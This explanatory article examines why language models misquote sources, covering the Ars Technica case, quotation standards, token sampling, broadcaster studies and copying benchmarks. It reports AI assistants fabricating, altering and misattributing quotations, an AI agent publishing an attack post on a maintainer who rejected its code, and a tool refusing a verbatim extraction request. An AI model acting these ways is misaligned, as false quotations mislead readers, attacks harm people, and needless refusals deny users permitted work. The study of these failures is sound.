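# Why language models misquote their sources, and how exact quotation can be secured

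## What does a quotation promise, and how does a language model write one?

A direct quotation, usually set inside quotation marks, presents its words as exactly those of a source. A paraphrase gives the source's meaning in other words. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write both, and they often put a paraphrase where a direct quotation belongs. They do so even when the user has supplied the source text. The error matters wherever readers rely on the wording without checking the source, as in a news story or a court filing.

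The technology site Ars Technica published one such error on February 13, 2026, in a story about Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library for the programming language Python. He had turned down a code change from an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision), and a blog post attacking him then appeared under the agent's name. He described the affair on his own blog. The Ars Technica story presented sentences as quotations from that blog, but Shambaugh had never written them.

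Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a note two days later. In it, he admitted to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and restated the rule: "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said."

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took the blame in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints at length. He was ill with COVID and working from bed. He wanted to add material from Shambaugh's post to a draft, so he tried using an experimental tool built on Claude Code to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards then pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and got "a paraphrased version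 of Shambaugh's words rather than his actual words". The paraphrase went into his notes and then into the draft. He did not check it against the post, and his co-author, Kyle Orland, trusted him to have the quotations right.

The site pulled the story the same Friday. (TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) puts the removal two days later, but that is the date of Fisher's note, and Edwards's statement also points to the Friday.) Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

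In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh first guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page, because his blog blocks AI scrapers, and had made up plausible quotations. If Edwards's account is right, the chatbot had the full text of the post. But Edwards pasted the text to ask about a refusal, so ChatGPT may have put false words inside quotation marks, or it may have written an accurate summary that Edwards, who had a fever, mistook for extracts.

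The words Ars Technica attributed to Shambaugh differ considerably from those in the AI Incident Database's copy of his post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Ars Technica quoted him as warning that false content can become "part of a persistent public record". The closest wording in the post is "Public records matter", which Shambaugh was quoting from the agent. Ars Technica also quoted him as writing that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". On that theme, he wrote more bluntly that "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible."

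An altered quotation changes the words of a real passage, while a fabricated quotation has no corresponding passage. Fisher described the Ars Technica sentences as "fabricated" and Edwards described them as "paraphrased". They fall somewhere between altered and fabricated, since they share themes with the post but match no particular sentence in it. In a clearer case of fabrication, the digital-rights group EFF found that a journalist had quoted two of its staff from articles neither had written, with links that led nowhere. He acknowledged that the quotations were bogus and attributed them to AI tools.

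### Four standards of sameness

Quotation marks have uses besides reporting speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sentence stating that "Bachelor" has eight letters, where the marks pick out a word without attributing it to anyone. When the marks do attribute words to a source, at least four standards are in use for how closely those words must match the original.

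The strictest standard for a quotation requires its exact characters, including spaces, to appear in the source as one unbroken run. A looser standard, which is what "verbatim" normally means, requires the same words in the same order. An editor or a program checks this after removing typographic differences between the two texts, such as curly or straight apostrophes, dash lengths, and line breaks. Publishers also permit marked edits, with an ellipsis where words have been omitted and square brackets around words the editor has added. An editor or a program can test such a quotation by cutting it at every ellipsis and bracket, then checking that each remaining piece is verbatim and that the pieces appear in the source's order. The loosest standard requires only the same meaning, or gist, which can't be tested by comparing strings.

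We can try them on a sentence from Shambaugh's post, addressed to whoever had started the agent: "I'm not upset and you can contact me anonymously if you'd like."

| Words printed as a quotation | Same characters | Same words | Marked edits only | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not upset and you can contact me anonymously if you'd like. | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same sentence with curly apostrophes | fail | pass | pass | pass |
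| I'm not upset and you can contact me anonymously … | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| I'm not angry, and you can write to me without giving a name. | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| I'm … upset … | fail | fail | pass | fail |

The second row is a problem for software because the database's copy of the post has straight apostrophes, while Shambaugh's blog has curly ones. A character-by-character comparison could therefore reject a perfect quotation at its first word. The copy also has stray asterisks around the word "today", apparently left over from italics.

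The last row shows that a quotation can meet a stricter standard and still fail a looser one. Replacing "not" with an ellipsis technically follows the rule for marked edits but reverses the meaning. Tests of wording also can't establish who was speaking. Shambaugh's post reproduces long stretches of the agent's attack on him, including the words "Let that sink in". A reporter who attributed those words to Shambaugh would be misquoting him, even though the wording would pass the strictest of the four tests.

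### Why the standard is disputed

Much everyday quotation is not word for word, and nobody minds. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig built a theory on this observation in *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990). In their view, quoting is a kind of demonstration, like walking a few steps to show how a friend limps. The speaker reproduces some aspects of the original, such as the tone, the attitude or a striking word, and leaves out the rest. A quotation of a sarcastic remark about the rain can therefore succeed by conveying the sarcasm, even if the words are quite wrong. The theory also covers cases that a word-for-word account handles badly, such as this sentence from speech recorded by Blackwell et al. (2015): "The cows were like, 'Mooo.'"

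Wade and Clark tested the idea in *Reproduction and Demonstration in Quotations* (1993). Participants memorised a dialogue and then retold it, with instructions to be either accurate or entertaining. Verbatim quotations came from the participants told to be accurate. Speakers reproduce wording more closely when the task calls for it, so loose quotation in conversation is not only a failure of memory.

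Some linguists concluded that theories of reported speech should abandon faithfulness to an original. Short, Semino and Wynne (2002) disagreed in *Revisiting the notion of faithfulness in discourse presentation using a corpus approach*. They noted that these calls had coincided with a shift of attention from written texts to speech, and proposed that the standard of faithfulness depends on context. This seems right, because someone quoting a person over dinner usually has no record to be faithful to, and the listener knows it, while a newspaper quoting a blog post can easily check the original. Even formal records are not always verbatim. Hansard, the official report of the British Parliament, leaves out repetitions and corrects obvious slips, which does not deceive readers who know about the practice.

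Journalists, though, have not always met the written standard. According to the Deseret News, the linguist Adrienne Lehrer compared press reports of the 1984 US presidential debates with tape recordings and found that 40 percent of the quotations in national publications were not verbatim. In one of her examples, a candidate asked, "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?" and was quoted as saying, "The real question is, will we be better off?" The printed version keeps the gist but turns a question into an assertion. Language Log's *Approximate quotations* (2012) describes journalists as routinely careless in this way but mostly not deceitful, and adds that tolerating carelessness makes deceit harder to police.

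In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court considered when an altered quotation can be libelous. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson complained that the writer Janet Malcolm had quoted him as saying things he had not said. As a public figure, he had to prove that she had published a falsehood knowingly or recklessly. He argued that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar or syntax should count as a knowing falsehood. The Court disagreed, reasoning that even careful reporters working from notes must reconstruct some of what they heard. It held that a deliberate alteration is a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning of what the speaker said. But it also rejected the lower court's more lenient test, which protected an altered quotation if it was a rational interpretation of the speaker's actual remarks. The Court reasoned that readers ordinarily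 take quotation marks to mean that they are reading the speaker's own words and not the writer's interpretation.

*Masson* therefore sets only a threshold for legal liability, and an altered quotation can be lawful but still inaccurate. The Ars Technica sentences might well be lawful, since they attribute to Shambaugh worries similar to his own, but they still break Fisher's rule.

Some evidence also suggests that readers remember a sentence's exact wording better from direct speech (Paul said, "I am hungry") than from indirect speech (Paul said that he was hungry) (Eerland, Engelen and Zwaan, 2013, *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Mental Representations*). If so, readers are more likely to remember false wording when it is presented as a quotation.

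Readers can reasonably expect a written quotation from a written source, then, to keep the same words in the same order, mark any edits, and preserve the meaning. The usual excuses for misquoting are that the speaker is working from memory or that nobody expected exactness. Neither obviously applies to a language model with the source pasted into the conversation. Understanding why it can still misquote requires some knowledge of how it generates text.

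### How a model produces quoted words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends that token to the sequence, the model computes new logits for the next position, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

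Suppose a user has pasted in Shambaugh's post and asked for a quotation, and the model has so far produced an opening quotation mark and the words "I'm not". Only three next words have logits high enough to matter: "upset" with 6, "angry" with 4 and "mad" with 3. (The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.) At a temperature of 1, "upset" has a probability of about 84 percent, "angry" 11 percent and "mad" 4 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "upset" rises to 98 percent, and at 2 it falls to 63 percent. At a temperature of zero, software conventionally always picks the token with the highest logit. This removes the randomness, but it helps only if that token is the right one, and if "angry" had the highest logit, the model would misquote the post every time.

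The logits depend on two sources of information. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed while the model is in use. They hold the grammar, facts and common phrases that the model has retained from its training text, along with some passages word for word. The other is the context, the text available to the model as it writes, including the user's request, any pasted document and the reply so far.

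The model uses the context through attention. At each position, it scores the earlier positions for relevance and blends in information from them in proportion to those scores. Attention can thus detect that "upset" followed "I'm not" in the pasted post and raise the logit of "upset"; some of the components that do this are called induction heads. The model's weights also raise the logit of whatever usually follows such words in English, which may be "angry". Both influences are combined in the same set of logits.

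Quoting from the context and quoting from the weights are therefore different tasks, even though the output looks alike. When a model quotes from its weights, which is called recall from training, it has no copy of the source to attend to. Shambaugh's post was too new to have been in ChatGPT's training data when Edwards used it, so any accurate quotation had to come from the text he pasted. Without that text, the model could only have invented a quotation.

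An ordinary language model has no separate operation for quoting, unlike a word processor, whose copy command duplicates stored characters and cannot swap one word for a synonym. The model treats the opening quotation mark as one more token. That token shifts the probabilities of what follows, since text after a quotation mark tends to read like speech, and a well-trained model may become much more likely to copy. But the model can still produce any word in its vocabulary at every step, including words that don't appear in the source, and no step in the process compares the finished quotation with the original.

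The longer a passage is, the less likely a model is to reproduce it exactly. The probability of an exact copy is the product of the probabilities of each correct token, given that all the earlier ones were correct. If each of these probabilities is 99 percent, a passage of 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, comes out exact only about 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per token, the figure is about 95 percent. In practice, the probability varies by token. It is close to 100 percent in the middle of a fixed phrase and lower where several words would fit. A wrong token becomes part of the context, so a model that writes "angry" where the source has "upset" continues as readily as it would have from the correct word. The resulting sentence is usually fluent, so readers often can't spot the error from the sentence alone.

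Many products combine the model with other software, and an agent can run a program that copies a passage from a file character by character. If the model then retypes the passage into its answer, it again predicts the text token by token.

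## How often do AI systems get quotations wrong?

The largest counts of misquotation by AI assistants come from public broadcasters, whose articles the assistants often cite. The BBC published the first in February 2025. In December 2024 it had asked four assistants (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity) 100 questions about the news, telling them to use BBC sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these companies' software from its website but lifted the block for the study. BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers.

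Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports that the BBC found eight quotations in AI responses that either differed from the cited BBC article or did not appear in it. In the announcement that Nieman Lab quotes, the BBC described these as "13% of the quotes sourced from BBC articles". But that percentage is eight divided by 62, which Tobitt gives as the number of responses that cited BBC quotations. The BBC therefore divided a count of quotations by a count of responses, although a response can contain several quotations.

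The mismatch can overstate the error rate but not understate it. Each of the 62 responses had at least one quotation, so the eight wrong quotations make up at most 13 percent of all quotations and affected at most 13 percent of responses. The sample is also small, and treating the 62 responses as independent trials gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 23 percent.

None of the eight errors came from ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence that it was better than the others. If ChatGPT supplied a quarter of the 62 responses and had the same 13 percent error rate as the rest, it would still have made no errors about one time in eight.

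### The international study

The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, they asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 common questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the common questions without knowing which assistant had written them, plus 353 answers to local questions. The figures below come from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and, except in the comparison of the two rounds, cover only the common questions.

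The prompts did not ask for quotations, yet 1,053 of the 2,709 answers (39 percent) contained at least one. The journalists judged whether the direct quotations in each of these answers accurately reflected the cited source. They were to mark an issue as "significant" if it materially affected the accuracy of the quotations, and as "some issues" otherwise.

| Assistant | Answers with a quotation | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
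|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) | 99 (34%) | 29 (10%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) | 192 (62%) | 6 (2%) |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) | 158 (60%) | 11 (4%) |
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) | 134 (71%) | 5 (3%) |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) | 583 (55%) | 51 (5%) |

The EBU's headline figure for quotations is the 12 percent of answers with significant issues. This standard is lenient, rather like the Supreme Court's in *Masson*, because a reworded quotation that keeps its meaning would count only as "some issues". Including answers with "some issues" raises the figure to 40 percent. Both figures also count quotations attributed to the wrong speaker, so the 40 percent overstates the amount of rewording.

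Gemini's poor result may partly reflect bad citations. The journalists compared each quotation with its cited source, so a genuine quotation with a wrong or missing link could easily fail. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of all its answers, compared with 24 percent or less for the others. Its answers also received the most "don't know" ratings.

Blocked websites probably don't explain most of the errors. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted their blocks during the study, and in 87 of the 128 answers with significant issues, the journalist said that a faulty quotation was attributed to his or her own organisation's content. The assistants were free to read those pages, but the answers and links that the broadcasters saved don't show whether they did, or what text each model had in its context as it wrote.

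The only direct comparison between the two rounds uses the BBC's own data, with 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second, which include answers to local questions. The share with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31 to 25 percent. The EBU gives no separate comparison for quotations. The BBC's 13 percent and the EBU's 12 percent aren't comparable, because the BBC counted any altered or missing quotation, while the EBU counted only serious faults. The BBC had also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round.

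According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat of the study appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### Four ways to get a quotation wrong

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) applies the verbatim standard (the exact words in the same order) and lists four ways assistants fail to meet it or misuse a quotation that meets it.

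The first is fabrication. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked Gemini whether the Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán was a dictator, it answered that he is described as Putin's bridgehead in the EU. Gemini put the description in quotation marks, but the phrase was not in the source it cited.

The second is alteration. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT about a trade war, it quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." ChatGPT answered in French, but translation doesn't account for the change from "thing to do" to "trade war". Radio-Canada's journalist offered a plausible explanation: several news outlets had reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only "stupid" in quotation marks. If ChatGPT drew on those reports, it included the reporter's words "trade war" in the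 quotation and attributed them to Trudeau.

The toolkit's other example of alteration changes the meaning more. Perplexity told ZDF that Turkey's strategic importance could not make up for its democratic backsliding, "and EU membership criteria remain unmet". It put this in quotation marks without naming a speaker. ZDF's article had correctly attributed the statement to the European Parliament, and the statement there ended by saying that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed a refusal to relax the criteria into a claim that Turkey has not met them.

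A quotation can be accurate word for word but attributed to the wrong person. In a response to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, ChatGPT attributed a description of Ukraine's minerals deal with the US as "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky. His economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it, as the cited article reported. The toolkit puts misleading descriptions of a speaker in the same category, such as when Perplexity called a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance a "commentator".

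The fourth failure is the unmarked quotation, in which the assistant copies a source's words without quotation marks, so the reader takes them for the assistant's own. The US broadcaster NPR caught Perplexity doing this and noted that it can count as plagiarism.

One answer can contain several types of misquotation. The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike and got three bad quotations. Two, attributed to the trade union Unite and to the city council, seem to be invented. The third altered a real statement by Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham, who had said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". In Perplexity's version they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". Perplexity kept the sum but replaced most of the words around it with synonyms, and printed the paraphrase in quotation marks under the heading "Key Quotes".

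The EBU does not break down its 128 serious cases by type, so it is unknown how many involve reworded quotations and how many involve invented ones. The distinction matters because an editor can correct a reworded quotation by finding the original passage, but has to remove an invented one.

### Errors that reached print

*Did I Really Say That?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports that the Dutch freelancer Menno van den Bos found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter. Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, was then a fellow for "Journalism and Society" at the publisher Mediahuis. Mediahuis suspended him.

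Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries. He wrote that he had put words in people's mouths "when I should have presented them as paraphrases". Benj Edwards gave a similar explanation for the Ars Technica story. But the CJR article's author, whom Vandermeersch had misquoted, rejected his explanation because there was nothing to paraphrase. One of his posts attributed quotations to eight people from a CJR project on the future of journalism. Van den Bos could not find those quotations anywhere, and the author could not find hers either. The quotations in that post, at least, were inventions. The other 14 posts might include milder cases.

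Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, which is about AI and truth, came out in May 2026. Within days, the New York Times was asking people quoted in it whether the words were theirs. Their replies, which appear in the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of the Times story, show a mixture of errors:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she had never said the words attributed to her.
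- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations from her book were not in it, and that they were wrong as well.
- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview and not in the book that Rosenbaum cited.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of a quotation but not the second. He found the ideas "concordant with my work" and would have accepted the sentence without quotation marks.

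Swisher's and Barrett's quotations were therefore invented, Broussard's is accurate but attributed to the wrong source, and McIntyre's is half genuine. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, later counted 26 quotations that did not hold up. Harbinger (2026), in *How AI Reshapes Reality (and Our Trust in It)*, refers to about 20 "AI-fabricated" quotations. The counts may differ only because a genuine quotation with the wrong source fails a check without being a fabrication.

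Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He believes AI also "fixed" some quotations during editing. The book has more than 400 citations, but a citation need not include a quotation, so dividing 26 by 400 would not give an error rate.

His account also suggests why such errors get published. Dead links and quotations with no source were easy to catch, but some of the errors that read smoothly remained after five rounds of editing. Plausible errors therefore make up a larger share of published misquotations than of all the misquotations the tools produce.

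The New York Times had recently made a similar mistake. On April 14, 2026, its Canada bureau chief quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The paper corrected the article on May 1, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The Times explained in its editors' note, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, that the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views "that A.I. rendered as a quotation". The corrected article quotes an April speech in which, according to the note, he did not use the word.

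In this case, an AI tool condensed a politician's general position and presented the summary as a direct quotation. If the summary was fair, the reader gets roughly the right view, but, as with Ars Technica, the words don't correspond to any particular passage.

### Are people any better?

Journalists misquoted people long before they had chatbots. Adrienne Lehrer checked the 1984 debate coverage and found that 40 percent of the quotations in national publications were not verbatim. The EBU's journalists found some fault with a quotation in the same percentage of the assistants' answers that contained quotations, but the units differ again, because this is a share of answers rather than of individual quotations.

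The two can be roughly reconciled. If every answer contains k quotations, and each is faulty with probability q independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one fault is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If 40 percent of answers are faulty and each answer contains one quotation, 40 percent of quotations are faulty. If each contains three, the share of faulty quotations falls to about 16 percent. The same calculation gives about 4 percent for significant issues, which affected 12 percent of answers. The EBU does not report how many quotations each answer had. Errors also cluster, as in the Birmingham answer, which would raise the rate per quotation. Still, the assistants may well have reworded a smaller share of their quotations than the American press did in 1984.

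That is less flattering to the assistants than it sounds, because the reporters were covering live speech, presumably often from notes, while the assistants were mostly citing web pages, where the text is fixed. Rewording a candidate's question, as in Lehrer's example, is also less serious than inventing a statement.

Most error rates from the scientific literature are not a human baseline for exact quotation, because they measure whether a claim matches the source cited for it. Researchers who study citations call a mismatch a "quotation error", whether or not the claim is in quotation marks. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way and cites two checks. One rated 81.2 percent of 3,347 citations in eight psychology journals accurate, and the other found an error rate of 25 percent among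 250 citations in prominent journals. Under this definition, an inaccurate paraphrase counts as a quotation error, while an altered quotation that keeps its meaning may not.

### Why there is no general rate

The 12 percent figure, like the others here, may not reflect how often current models misquote. The EBU tested free products from mid-2025, when ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. By October 16 of that year, before the EBU published its results, ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5. Newer models may copy more reliably, but we can't tell from the EBU's data.

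The published cases are even less suitable. They came to light because somebody became suspicious, and they reflect the writer's habits as well as the tool's behaviour. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, describes Press Gazette's running list of such incidents, but the list can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-supplied quotations were correct, or were wrong and went unnoticed.

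The broadcasters also tested whole products, in which an assistant had to search the web, choose pages, decide whether to quote at all and then write the answer. A wrong quotation could start at any of these steps. The search might miss the right article, the article might itself misquote somebody, or the model might change correct words in its context. Only the last is a copying error, and to measure it, researchers have to give the model the passage and compare what it writes with the original.

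## Can models copy a passage that is in front of them?

The best models can copy at least a sentence or two of prose accurately when clearly told to quote exactly. In a test from September 2026, two of them copied hundreds of quotations from medical guidelines with almost no errors. Smaller models often failed the same test, and even large models can fail when passages are longer, more repetitive or have less clear boundaries.

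### Contracts, articles, code and random strings

The strictest test dates from October 2026. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, gave models a document and asked for a particular part of it, word for word. They set four tasks:

- **Contracts** (141 test items). The model finds several named clauses in a contract from a US company filing and returns them in JSON, a structured data format.
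- **Scientific articles** (145 items). The model gets the opening words of a passage in a medical paper, such as a description of a laboratory procedure, and returns the whole passage.
- **Code** (229 items). The model briefly explains a block of Python and then quotes it.
- **Random strings** (250 items). The model copies a made-up encryption key, a long run of letters, digits and symbols with no meaning.

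The prompt told the models to preserve the source's wording exactly. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero and scored the answers by exact match, so one wrong character failed the whole answer. (Their software did ignore blank lines, spaces at either end and, in the code task, a uniform shift in indentation.) These are the percentages of answers that matched, before any extra training:

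| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 68 | 54 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 77 | 80 | 67 |
| Ministral-8B | 19 | 41 | 96 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33 | 80 | 66 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42 | 80 | 91 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 77 | 97 | 99 |

The first three models are small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and the next two are older, lightweight commercial ones. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro is both large and recent.

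DeepSeek copied 99 percent of the random strings but only 56 percent of the contract clauses. Random strings are the purest test of copying because the model can't guess the next character from its knowledge of the language. They are also long. The sample in the paper has more than 600 characters even with its middle cut out. So an inability to copy long text can't explain most of DeepSeek's failures on contracts.

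Part of the explanation is that each contract item requires several clauses (four in the paper's sample), and all must be right. If a model gets each clause right 87 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right about 57 percent of the time, which is close to DeepSeek's score. The model must also write the clauses as JSON, with every line break written as the code `\n`.

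The reference answers are also a problem. In the contract sample, the reference answer includes a document stamp, "201380721_5", that ended up in the middle of a sentence. A model would fail if it left the stamp out, as a careful editor would. In the sample from a scientific article, the reference answer omits a bracketed citation number that is in the source as the paper prints it, so a model that copied the sentence faithfully would fail. Two samples can't show how common such faults are, but they suggest that some of the "errors" are disagreements about what to copy.

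The effects of extra training also support this. Training on 658 contract examples raised Qwen3-4B's score on contracts from 6 to 90 percent, but training on 2,250 random strings raised its score on random strings only from 54 to 56 percent. The model seems to have quickly learned the contract task's conventions, such as the format and what to include, while its basic copying hardly improved. Training can improve copying too, since the two larger of the small models rose to 90 and 98 percent on random strings.

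Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Rewording the article prompt cut Qwen3-8B's score from 77 to 56 percent, while rewording the code prompt raised its score from 80 to 90 percent. Each figure in the table is therefore only a rough measure of how well a model can copy.

### Slips and wrong endings

Zhang and colleagues describe two main types of error. In the first, the model departs from the source partway through by writing a plausible but wrong token. When copying one random string, it wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied everything around it correctly. In prose, an error like this makes a direct quotation inaccurate.

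In the second type of mistake, the model stops in the wrong place. Often it continues past the end of the requested passage, but it can also stop too soon. When asked for the full description of a laboratory procedure, one model stopped after the first sentence, which ended with a supplier's address, "(Invitrogen, Carlsbad, CA)." It left out the next sentence, "Control cells were transfected with empty vector."

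For quotation, the second type usually matters much less. The copied words are still verbatim, so the quotation is shorter or longer than the user wanted, but not false. It can still mislead if it omits a sentence containing an important qualification. Exact match treats both types as equally wrong, and the paper doesn't report how many failures were of each type, so the scores are a lower bound on how often the models avoided changing any words.

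Both types tend to occur where the model's choice is close. Zhang and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-8B with a margin: the logit of the next token in the source, minus the logit of its strongest rival. In the earlier example of Shambaugh's sentence, "upset" had a logit of 6 and "angry" had 4, so the margin was 2. Most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins. Slips typically occurred where the correct token fell just below a rival, and overruns where the next source token stayed just above the alternative, although the passage should have ended. (CopyGen, the decoder that the paper introduces, works by adjusting these close calls.)

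Random sampling did not cause the errors, since the temperature was zero. Raising it to 0.7 hardly changed Qwen3-8B's scores on contracts, articles or code.

### How errors add up with length

Small error rates per token add up over a passage, as the 50-token calculation showed. A model that copies each token with 99.9 percent accuracy gets a 200-token quotation (roughly 150 words) entirely right only about 82 percent of the time (0.999 to the power of 200). To get 99 percent of such quotations exactly right, it can make only about one error in 20,000 tokens.

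This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. In fact, a few tokens with narrow margins account for most of the risk. Errors may also cluster in difficult passages, leaving more of the others exact. Suppose a model makes two errors while copying ten 200-token passages. Eight passages are exact if the errors fall in different passages, and nine are exact if they fall in the same one. The calculation therefore can't predict how a particular model will do on a particular text.

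### Why repetition makes copying harder

Length is not the only reason a string can be hard to copy. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models in June 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In the first task, the models had to copy strings of only two symbols. The researchers built some of these by taking a string and adding a random symbol, followed by a copy of the original string. Starting from 0, this might give 010 and then 0100010. Each round roughly doubles the length, and the test strings had between 128 and 4,095 symbols. Other strings were about 95 percent a's, with b's scattered among them.

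The second task was closer to ordinary office work. The models had to rewrite 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements as a Python list, which mostly means copying the numbers and putting brackets around them. The numbers came from simulated signals, such as a swinging pendulum, and the sequence repeated every 2 to 10 entries.

All the strings fit well within the models' context windows, but every model failed on a substantial share of them. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50 percent.

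To isolate the effect of repetition, Wen and colleagues kept every string at 1,000 letters. They filled each string by repeating a random block of 4 to 10 letters, then changed each letter with a set probability. If that probability is 2 percent, about 92 percent of four-letter blocks stay intact, while at 25 percent about 32 percent do. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks stayed intact and the string was therefore more repetitive.

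The proposed explanation starts from two ways to copy a string. A model can track position, writing the 40th symbol by looking up the 40th symbol of the source. Or it can match local context, finding where the last few symbols it wrote appear in the source and writing whatever comes next. Induction heads work this second way. Matching fails when the same run of symbols occurs more than once. In the string 0110111, the run 011 is followed by 0 the first time and by 1 the second time, so a model that looks back only three symbols can't tell which to write.

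Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models copy using an unreliable mixture of position tracking and context matching. Position tracking works poorly at lengths unlike those in training, and context matching on repetitive text. They found signs of both methods in a small model they had trained to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. When the model failed on a string of 100, it attended to the correct positions but also, at regular intervals, to wrong positions nearby.

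They also proved that a model with two layers can track position well enough to copy binary strings up to a limit that grows with the size of its weights. So the weakness seems to come from what models learn in training rather than from what they are able to represent. The researchers could not inspect GPT-5.5 or Gemini in the same way, so their diagnosis of those models is based on the fact that they make errors under the same conditions.

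The random strings from *When Copying Is Hard* provide some independent support. DeepSeek V4 Pro copied 99 percent of them, although it was one of the models that did badly on binary strings. A run of four or five characters almost never recurs in a random string with dozens of different characters, so context matching nearly always finds the right place.

### A second dimension for position

Wen and colleagues propose changing how models represent position. Most current models use RoPE, which encodes the distance between two tokens in the attention calculation. When a model copies a string of n tokens, each token it needs lies a little more than n tokens back, so the distance varies with the string's length.

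Their alternative, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column, like a cell in a spreadsheet, and starts a new row at every line break. If the source string is on one line and the copy is on the next, each token is in the same column as its copy or a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is.

To test it, they trained pairs of otherwise identical models on ordinary web text and then on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. These are the results for models with 1.4 billion weights on strings with many more of one symbol than the other:

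| String length | RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| About 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% |
| About 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% |
| About 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% |

The 2D-RoPE model did about as well as the other on common-sense questions, so the change did not obviously harm its general ability. It is less clear how well the skill carries over to other strings, because the paper gives two very different scores for recursive strings, which were not part of the training. At the longest length, the main table gives 87.3 percent, while the appendix gives 1.8 percent for what appears to be the same model and setting.

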